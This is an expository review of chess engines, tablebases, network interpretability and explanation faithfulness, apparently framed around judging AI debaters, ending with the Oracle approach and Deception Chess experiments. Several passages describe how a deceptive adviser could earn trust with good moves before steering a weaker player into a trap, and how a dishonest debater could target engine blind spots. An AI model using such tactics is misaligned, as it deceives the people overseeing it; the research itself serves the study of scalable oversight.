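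Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8, and Black's king is checkmated on a8. One ply earlier, the rook might have been on c1, so the program marks that position as won for White. One ply before that, Black's king might have been on b8. Its only legal move from there is to a8, so the program marks that position as lost for Black. The program does all this without a static evaluation. Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program needs finished tables for the positions they lead to. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that researchers also use retrograde analysis to solve whole games, and that they have solved checkers.

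The chess tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *Op1* gives the number of legal positions as about 4.2 × 10^14 with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. It also describes a partial set of eight-piece tables, covering positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until someone makes a capture. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known result, which saves the builders most of the work on promotions. The set contains only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of those that people reach in practice.

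Full eight-piece tables are not expected soon. A forum user replying to Nordlandia's question in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) estimated that building the largest pawnless tables would take a computer with at least 37.2 terabytes of shared memory.

Tablebases have revealed mistakes in some famous games. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew from a position that was winning for White, though Lichess describes the win as tricky even with an engine's help. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports a forced mate in 549 moves with seven pieces, and a win in 584 moves with eight pieces and no pawns. Nobody can explain wins this long in ordinary chess terms, but people have good reason to believe them because they come from a simple method that anyone can check.

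### Leela against the tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on nine endings with three or four pieces. They used only positions where a wrong move could change the result, and counted a mistake when Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a weak network from an early stage of training and a strong one from 2021, each with and without search. The table totals the results for all 20.7 million positions.

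| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes, leaving about one mistake per 29,000 positions. Training made an even larger difference, since the weak network with search still made over three times as many mistakes as the strong network without search.

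The error rate is much higher than average in some kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the positions with a queen against a rook were draws, and in these the strong network without search made a mistake about 2% of the time, compared with 0.15% in the won positions. It also tended to make more mistakes in positions whose distance from mate was rare for the ending. A dishonest debater could look for such positions, so a judge should not rely on the average error rate.

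A little search can also replace a correct move with a worse one. In one position, the strong network's policy output slightly favoured a pawn move that wins. But its value output scored a king move that only draws higher, and the search chose the king move at every setting up to 1,600 steps. The search was deep enough to confirm the win after about 2,200 steps, and it chose the pawn move from 2,700 steps. In another position, the network gave 0.91 to a king move that only draws, where 0 is a draw and 1 is a certain win. The search needed about 12,000 steps to correct that score.

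*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines in endings with three to five pieces. Both had settings meant to match a rating of 2850, far below full strength. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Both made far fewer mistakes in the four endings that the researchers repeated with a search of up to 400 nodes.

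These figures measure only the accuracy of moves. An engine can choose the right move while badly misjudging the position, so its evaluations may be wrong more often than its moves. The figures also come from endings with very few pieces. Nobody knows the true error rate in the middlegame, because no tablebase covers it.

### Fortresses

In a fortress, one side has a large material advantage but can't break through the other side's defences. Engines often wrongly score such positions as winning, and even an enormous search can fail to correct the error, because the extra pieces are still on the board at the end of every line.

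*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish evaluated its own position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. The paper estimates that +3 meant a winning chance of more than 99%, but the game ended in a draw. A network of the same general design as Leela's put the chance of a draw at 76% in a single pass, without searching.

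*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed a test that requires no understanding of the position. If a position is really winning, a deeper search should find progress towards the win, and the evaluation should rise. In a fortress there is no progress to find, so the evaluation levels off.

In one of Guid and Bratko's examples, White can take Black's queen with a knight, and all the leading programs of the time did so. After Black recaptures and White opens the position with a few pawn moves, White has a queen against a bishop but can't break through. The program Rybka still put White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing the knight round to win a pawn. They then tested 12 fortresses from an endgame manual with Rybka and another program, Houdini, and the evaluations levelled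 off in all 12.

All 12 positions were fortresses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test raises a false alarm in a won position. The paper gives two examples of false alarms. When an older version of Rybka searched at least four plies, it gave every win with king and rook against a lone king the same score, 4.92, so the score didn't show which positions were closer to mate. Searching ten plies, it played 100 games from positions where mate was 16 moves away, and in 19 of them it failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow.

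In the other example, the evaluation stayed flat up to 20 plies, but White could win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first at 17 plies. They recommend treating a flat evaluation as a reason to examine the other moves more closely. A judge could likewise respond to a flat evaluation by asking the debater who claims a win to show some progress.

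### What a second opinion is worth

When no tablebase covers a position, researchers often treat a strong engine's evaluation as correct. Tang and colleagues, for example, calculated piece values with Stockfish 17 at a depth of 20 plies and called them "ground truth". The usual ways to check such evaluations are to search deeper or to use a different engine.

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) used a deeper search and a second engine to check 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 had scored within 10 centipawns of zero at 28 plies. At up to 36 plies, the scores of 267 positions (16%) moved outside that range. Leela, searching 800 nodes, agreed with Stockfish on all but one position.

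Agreement like this is strong evidence only if the engines make different mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each engine is wrong on 1% of positions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one position in 10,000, so when they agree, the chance of error is only about 0.01%. But if the engines share half of their mistakes, the chance of error when they agree is still about 0.5%.

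Stockfish and Leela may share some mistakes because Stockfish was trained on Leela's scores. Even two engines that share no data may have the same weaknesses if they learned from similar games, because certain kinds of positions were rare in both sets of games.

Disagreement between engines can be more useful. Sadmine and colleagues found that in drawn positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela without search made mistakes 3.4% of the time and Stockfish 0.5%. In drawn positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, the rates were 3.6% for Leela and 7.5% for Stockfish. In at least some of these positions, one engine must have been wrong where the other was right, and comparing them would have flagged those mistakes. It would also have flagged the fortress, which one network rated as probably a draw while Stockfish showed +7.

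Small disagreements between engines are too common to mean much. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (Guid and Bratko) lists the scores that ten programs, each searching 12 plies, gave to a position from a 1914 game. The scores ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, and two successive versions of one program differed by 0.35.

Researchers can also train engines to differ. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained a team of AlphaZero players with an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from each other. On five sets of hard puzzles, the team found more solutions than AlphaZero alone, and more varied teams did better. One measure counted a puzzle as solved if any member found the answer. A judge without the answer would still have to decide which member to believe, so the researchers also tested ways for the team to choose among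 its members' moves.

Two engines can also agree on an evaluation of zero for a position where people score better with one side. In Park's positions, human results often favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points after allowing for the players' ratings. In 71 of the positions, the results of two separate groups of players favoured the same side by at least five points. The evaluation of zero may still be correct, since it describes play between engines.

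### A weak engine grading world champions

The opposite problem arises when the engine is weaker than the players it grades. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the program Crafty to compare the 14 world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty searched over 37,000 positions from their title matches. Guid and Bratko measured how far Crafty's evaluation of each champion's move fell below its evaluation of the move it rated highest, then averaged these differences for each champion. José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average loss. When they adjusted for how complicated the positions were, Kramnik came first.

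Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the players it was evaluating. The computer scientist Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the study measured only which champion played most like Crafty. By that standard Crafty would rank first, and a much stronger program would rank lower because it would choose different moves. One of his examples was a crushing bishop move that Garry Kasparov played in 2001. Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and left it out of its top 20 moves.

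The researchers' first reply, which appeared with Riis's criticism, was a simple model. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the program finds it with probability c, and there are n inferior moves that each of them is equally likely to choose by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the program will agree with the player's move with probability

p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

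With c at 70% and n at 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are too low, but they rank the players correctly. In this model, the ranking is correct whenever c is above 1/(n + 1), about 9% here, so even a very weak program could rank the players given enough positions.

The model depends on mistakes being independent, an assumption Riis disputed. If the 70% player made the same mistakes as the program in the same positions, that player would score 100% and come first.

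Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) then tested whether the ranking would change with a stronger program or a deeper search. They concluded that this was unlikely for players whose scores differed significantly. Crafty ranked Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz in the same places at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. In the later article by Guid and Bratko, three stronger programs also put these three players in the same order at every depth. But when the researchers repeated the full study with the strongest of these programs, Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, and Bobby Fischer did much better than before.

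*Chess Performance Benchmarking* objects that the champions' ranking did vary with search depth, and that Crafty's ability to rank them still needs justifying. Both accounts can be right, because search depth changed the order only of champions whose scores were close. Even a stable ranking can be wrong if all the programs favour the same style, such as Capablanca's preference for simple positions.

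A stronger engine doesn't fully solve the problem. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that Jean-Marc Alliot later analysed over two million positions from champions' games with a strong engine on 640 processors. But Riis had already pointed out that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. Which of these moves is best in practice depends on the opponent.

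The study suggests that a weak judge in a debate may be able to tell which of two advisers is more reliable over thousands of positions, provided the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. This doesn't help the judge evaluate a single move; for example, Crafty could rank Kasparov near the top and still reject his best move.

### Which errors each tool would expose

The table compares the tools on five kinds of error. The column for lines assumes that an opponent may choose the replies, and the last column assumes that a tablebase covers the position.

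| Error | Line of moves | Playout | Consistency checks | Tablebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a short tactic | yes | yes | sometimes, after the recommended move | yes |
| Scoring a fortress as a win | no, the line ends with extra material | yes, if the defender holds it | rarely | yes |
| Adding a bonus for White | no | only over many games | yes, with the colours swapped | only if the bonus changes the verdict |
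| A weakness shared by both players | no | no | rarely | yes |
| Giving +30 to a level position | no | only over many games | rarely | no |

A tablebase doesn't help in the last row because it can't measure White's practical chances in a drawn position.

Researchers can also use tablebases to measure how well the other tools work. They can choose positions with known results, give a judge only a line of moves or a set of playouts, and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict.

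## Can an engine's judgment be put into words that a person can check?

People could argue with an engine's evaluation, as they can with a coach's opinion, if its network relied on ideas they have words for. Some researchers have looked for such ideas inside the networks. Others have tried to write explanations using only the engine's moves and evaluations.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so nobody taught it about king safety or the value of a bishop. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in its network. The network processes a position in 20 layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. For each concept and each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from that layer's numbers. Some concepts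 came from an old version of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops.

The probes could estimate many of the concepts well. Their accuracy usually stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from differences in piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting piece weights were close to the values beginners learn. Material affected the output early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author of the paper, had noticed a similar order when comparing games between early versions of AlphaZero.

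A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. One of Stockfish's terms scores the imbalance between the two sides' pieces. Probes could estimate this term from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the term added almost nothing to predictions of the value output. An explanation that mentioned imbalance would describe something in the network, but probably not a reason for its evaluation. The researchers also searched the layers for patterns without naming any concepts first, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

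Some of an engine's preferences may have no good chess reason. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, many players consider moving the knight to f6 and moving the pawn to a6 equally good for Black. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. An adviser could write a sensible case for either move, but that case wouldn't explain why one network strongly preferred the knight move and another the pawn move.

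### Future moves inside Leela's network

The reason for a move may also be a calculation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network that chose moves in a single pass, without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

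Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test which squares mattered. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the strong network's choice but not the weaker one's. They then ran the strong network on the changed position and copied the numbers for one square into its run on the original position. If the output changed a lot, it depended on the information stored for that square.

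In a middle layer, the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Copying its numbers typically reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, the most sensitive other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify White's second move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

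In such a puzzle, "the knight move allows mate on h4" is a correct reason for the move and probably also part of how the network chose it. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with a forced win that the network had found, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. A quiet position that an engine scores at +30 may have no decisive line.

### When the network discards the right move

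Sandmann and colleagues found that the same network can calculate a winning move and then play another. They worked out which move it would play if each layer in turn were the last. They studied 8,648 of what they call forgotten puzzles, in which the network would have played the correct move if it had stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described were still present.

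The discarded move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. The late layers increasingly favoured safety over attack. To test whether this shift caused the network to discard the moves, the researchers altered the numbers in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

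Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the answer. Suppose an adviser explains one of these quiet moves by saying that the sacrifice doesn't work. This is wrong about the position, though a club player might find it convincing. It is also unfaithful, because the network had found that the sacrifice works. "The move keeps the king safe" would be closer to the real reason, but it leaves out the win that the network passed over. The network's two outputs also disagreed in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, where its value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

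The full engine recovers the lost solutions if it searches long enough. Its final choice then depends on the network's preferences and the thousands of positions it searched, so a faithful explanation would have to cover both.

Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a Leela network so that the language model could use the network's internal numbers while writing. The combined system, QUEEN, first learned to answer questions about pieces and legal moves, whose answers a program could check. It then learned to write explanations by imitating examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, it repeatedly analysed the positions that followed its best candidate moves, combined the analyses into an explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Over seven rounds of this, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's blitz rating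 on Lichess.

Even with this connection, QUEEN's explanations may not describe how Leela reached its evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues judged the system by the strength of its moves, its success at solving puzzles, and the coherence of its text as rated by other language models. These tests don't measure whether the text describes what happened inside the network.

A judge doesn't always need a faithful explanation. A forced checkmate proves that White is winning, however the engine found it. Faithfulness matters more when the judge can't check the position and has to decide how far to trust the engine. For example, a judge who knew that a network tends to reject sacrifices could ask for a deeper search whenever a sacrifice was available.

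### Teaching world champions by example

The probes in the AlphaZero study could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts new to people in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights on the numbers in one layer of the network. To find the weights, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it also examined. The weighted total had to be higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of an inferior one, or lower if the concept was something to avoid. The method also kept the weights small, so that most were zero.

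This produced many candidate concepts. The researchers wanted ones that a weaker player could learn, so for each concept they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know it. They required that version to match the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

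To check that a concept was new, the researchers tried to reconstruct it from patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in its response to grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games worked better. This test removed another 27.1% of the concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to learn three or four of the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

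| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the puzzles shows why such a concept is hard to put into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

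Strong players already know the idea of provoking a weakness, but it is hard to see that it justifies a queen sacrifice in this position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach strategic goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may not fully capture the concept, and it would fit many chess plans.

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample is small. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If studying had no effect, there would still be about a 5% chance of improvement on at least 8 of the 10 concepts where scores changed. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of better, equal and worse results gives a standard error of at least 0.3.

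The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The results therefore suggest that the world's best players can learn to predict more of AlphaZero's moves from a few examples. They are weaker evidence that the players learned these particular concepts, and they don't show that a club player could do the same.

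### Turning a strategy into prose

Cui and colleagues tested a more direct use of words. For each puzzle, Stockfish produced a small tree of moves, with the best move at each of the solver's turns and the three best replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turned this tree into a written plan, and another player tried to follow the plan without seeing the tree.

The table gives results for two OpenAI models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, playing 100 Lichess puzzles. The opponent could leave the main line, as in the harder test with the students. The scores are again on a winning-chance scale.

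| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |

Stockfish scored 0.877 when it played the same puzzles itself. The text written from the tree closed about 75% of the gap between o3's unaided play and Stockfish's, and the tree closed about 90%. The text lost some of the detail about what to do after particular replies. Asking o3 to criticise and revise its text restored this detail and raised o3's score as a player to 0.851. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the text, its revision made the text less useful.

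Concept names alone did not help o3. A player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) still has to find the fork. The weaker model gained more from concepts, especially when o3 had turned them into text. In that case, some of the gain came from moves o3 suggested from its own knowledge of chess.

Prose has the advantage of being shorter than the tree. The tree grows exponentially with the number of opponent replies it covers, and with six replies per turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read. The written plans grew much more slowly and worked about as well.

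The students gained much less than o3 did. In their harder test, o3's text raised their average score by 0.076 and o3's own score by 0.232. So a language model's performance is a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

This kind of test rewards text that communicates good moves, whether or not it gives reasons for them. For example, "Check with the rook, and if the king goes to the corner, bring the queen to h5" could score very well. A player could use this advice to play the position out, but a judge would learn little from it about why White is better.

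### Reasons that have to work in new positions

Press and Golubev tested the reasons themselves. They asked language models to explain the difference between a good move and a worse one in terms of motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks. The models write each motif as a short program, so anyone can run it on any board. A useful motif should be present in positions that follow the good move and absent from those that follow the worse one.

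Many motifs pass this test by accident. In one example, the best move was to capture a pawn on d4, and the second-best was to capture on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the positions after the capture on d4 and false in those after the capture on b5, but it does little to explain why one side was better.

To catch such accidents, the researchers added positions they call nearby negatives. They followed a good line after the capture on d4, then had the player who was ahead make a weaker move that lost the advantage. The resulting position looked much like the good ones, and Black still had a pawn on d6. The motif wrongly identified this position as good.

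Each motif was tested on 24 positions that the model had not seen: eight good ones, eight that followed the worse move, and eight nearby negatives. Its score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. A motif that is correct on all of the first two groups but wrong on every nearby negative scores 0, even though its accuracy over all 24 positions is 67%.

The eight models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for motifs. The best averaged 17.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of Fable 5's motifs was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

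The researchers' own method, BinProp, makes the model find general motifs before it explains any particular move. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program counts how often it occurs in 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better off and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse off. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. The program rejects motifs that occur about equally often in both sets or mostly repeat an earlier one. After 100 proposals, BinProp explains a particular move with the motifs that differ widely in frequency between the two sets and also fit the positions that follow the move.

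BinProp improved the scores of all eight models and raised Fable 5's average to 29.6%, the highest in the study. But guessing yes or no at random would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right and the score is the worst of the three results. Real motifs can do worse than chance because related boards look alike, so a motif often applies to all of them or to none and gets a whole group wrong. BinProp's motifs are much better than the ones the models gave when asked directly, but they still often fail to distinguish a good position from a near miss.

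Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true rate could be 50%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. On the questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but that figure comes from 71 choices and its interval also includes 50%.

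A further experiment gives better evidence that the scores measure something useful. Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs to estimate Stockfish's evaluation of a position, giving each motif a weight and adding up the weights of those present. Estimates from sets with higher motif scores more often matched Stockfish's on which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

Such a weighted total comes close to the stable kind of argument that the newer debate protocols need, because it includes both the separate signs and a rule for combining them. But it only approximates the engine's evaluation. Press and Golubev also say that their scores don't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning.

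### Checking commentary claim by claim

Most explanations are ordinary prose, not programs. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, developed a way to check prose. They divide it into small claims, and a language model with access to chess tools checks each one. In one example, a commentary praises a queen move to e4 because it centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The queen does reach the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

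The researchers applied this method to commentary on 325 moves. For 125 of those moves, they also had a list of the main ideas from expert commentary. The table shows how often four models made false claims and how many of the experts' ideas they mentioned, with and without chess tools to consult while writing.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas, no tools | Expert ideas, with tools |
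|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The tools made all four models more accurate, but GPT-5.4 mentioned no more of the experts' ideas than it did without them. A writer can know which squares a queen attacks and still not know which fact about the position matters.

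The tools helped most with recognising bad moves. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. The tools included Stockfish, so this mainly shows that the model can report an engine's evaluation. A judge who doubted Stockfish would learn little from the model's agreement with it.

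An earlier method, which gives a language model engine analysis and asks it to rate a commentary as a whole, missed many errors. It gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. In a larger test, it gave at least 4 out of 5 for relevance to 40% of the 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims had errors.

Hebbar and colleagues asked four experienced players to review 50 of the verdicts. When the method marked a claim as wrong, each player agreed at least 83% of the time. When it marked a claim as correct, they agreed between 14% and 57% of the time. A failed check is therefore much more informative than a passed one, as with the consistency checks. The method also skips claims that the tools can't test, such as many about long-term plans, and these are often the ones a judge most needs help with.

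### Sounding right, predicting the move and exposing a mistake

An explanation may also fail to identify the move it is meant to explain. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026), the language model GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. A program removed the move names from the explanations, and a second model tried to guess each move from the position and the remaining text.

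When the second model was also GPT-4.1-mini, it guessed the chosen move 38–40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, but the correct move only 6–9% of the time. Two other models guessed the chosen move only 6–10% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini did better partly because it tends to choose the same moves. On a set of 50 puzzles, one of the other models guessed 4.7% of the moves from the position alone and 7.3% with the edited explanation, so the reasons themselves added very little. It guessed 68% when the text still named the move.

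Explanations that used familiar chess terms made the chosen move easier to guess, but the move was not much more likely to be correct. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini could guess the chosen move 55% of the time when the explanation mentioned a standard idea for that ending, and 26% of the time when it did not. The chosen move was correct 14% of the time with a standard idea and 11% without one. In rook endings, the moves were correct less often when the explanation mentioned a standard idea. GPT-4.1-mini is a weak player, and only about half of its moves were legal, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

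Parfenova concludes that sounding plausible, matching the chosen move and being correct are separate properties of an explanation. In the Elephant Trap, "White should take the pawn on d5 because Black's knight is pinned to the queen" sounds right to a judge who is a beginner. It would also correctly predict the choice of a program that fell for the trap, but the move is a mistake.

The sentence is still useful because an opponent can test it. If the pin protects White, Black's knight can't safely move. The opponent can move it anyway and show within a few plies that the pin fails. "White gets active play in the centre" would sound just as sensible but give the opponent nothing definite to refute.

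The titled players' preferences mostly show which explanations sound right to experts. The tests with grandmasters and edited explanations measure how well people or models can predict a system's choices. The nearby negatives and the claim-by-claim checks come closer to what a judge needs, because they can show that a stated reason is false or irrelevant. But none of these studies measured how many incorrect evaluations people rejected when given explanations of both correct and incorrect ones.

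If one debater says that White is better because of an active bishop, the opponent could challenge that reason by looking for a nearby negative, a similar position with the same bishop and no advantage. But Press and Golubev used Stockfish to decide which positions kept the advantage, so their test depends on Stockfish's evaluations being right. In a fortress, where an engine wrongly scores an extra queen as winning, the reason "White has an extra queen" could pass the test perfectly. The judge would then have a clear, checkable reason for a false evaluation, and would discover the error only when White failed to make progress.

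## What happens when honest and lying advisers argue over a move?

A player who can't check an adviser's reasons can still try to work out whether the adviser is honest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using chess to study how well this works. An "oracle" here is an AI system that can only exchange messages with people. The researchers wanted to know whether people could use a powerful oracle that might be hostile.

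### An adviser of unknown loyalty

In the proposed game, the player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets one AI adviser for the whole game. The adviser is randomly assigned to help the player win or to make the player lose. Both kinds of adviser are far better at chess than the player, who knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have. Before every move, the adviser sends a message, which may contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The odds are bad enough that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who always ignored it, so the player can gain only by telling good advice from bad.

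One thing to measure is how likely a loyal adviser has to be before the player should listen at all. Suppose the player wins half of all games without advice. Listening to a loyal adviser adds G percentage points to the winning chance, and listening to a deceptive one takes away L. If p is the probability that the adviser is loyal, listening pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

A player who obeys every message might see their chance of winning go from 50% to 90% with a loyal adviser and to 10% with a deceptive one. G and L are then both 40, and listening helps only if p is above 50%. A player who recognises most bad advice might fall only to 40% with the deceptive adviser. If that player still accepts all the good advice, the threshold is 10 / (40 + 10), or 20%. But caution also leads players to reject good moves that look odd. If the loyal adviser then raises the chance of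 winning only to 65%, the threshold is 10 / (15 + 10), or 40%. Miller and colleagues gave 20% and 40% as examples of possible findings, and thought the higher figure would be worse news for anyone hoping to use a powerful oracle.

To test whether the player listens to the adviser, they would have the player choose a move before reading the adviser's message, then allow only that move or one the adviser suggested. They would also watch for games in which the player is close to losing. A player in that position would take advice from almost anyone, so those games wouldn't measure trust.

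A deceptive adviser has a difficult job. Obvious blunders would give it away, so it has to find moves that look good but fail a few moves later. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player may still notice it and stop listening to the adviser. If the adviser starts with strong moves to win trust, the player may reach a position good enough to win without further help.

Endgame databases show that perfect play can look strange to people, and a player on guard against deception is likely to reject a strange move even when it comes from a loyal adviser. Miller and colleagues concluded that a loyal adviser may need to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. Reassuring words won't help, because a deceptive adviser can copy anything a loyal one writes.

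An adviser can prove its loyalty only by doing something a deceptive adviser would not. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which the player must open two of many doors, and the adviser suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A loyal adviser points to the great prize first. A deceptive adviser never would, because it would then have only the small prize left to withhold. A player who finds the great prize can therefore safely follow the second suggestion.

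The researchers then add a trap that harms the player only if its door is opened second. Suppose the great prize is worth 10 and the trap is worth -100. A deceptive adviser now gains by directing the player to the great prize first, because the player then trusts the second suggestion, opens the trap, and ends up with a net loss of 90. Good advice about the first door therefore no longer proves that the adviser is honest. Chess is closer to this second version, because one bad move can outweigh many good ones.

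The paper also describes how AI systems could learn all four roles (the player, the opponent and the two advisers) over many practice games, but it reports no experiments.

### Two games with one honest adviser and two liars

In 2023 a group of chess players tried a similar experiment with human advisers, after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested it. A weak player faced a chess program and discussed each move in an online chat with three stronger players, one honest and two lying. Zane (2023), who organised the first game and was its honest adviser, describes it in *Deception Chess*. The table compares that game with the second.

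| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | rated about 800–900 | beginner |
| Advisers | about 1500–1600 | about 1900 |
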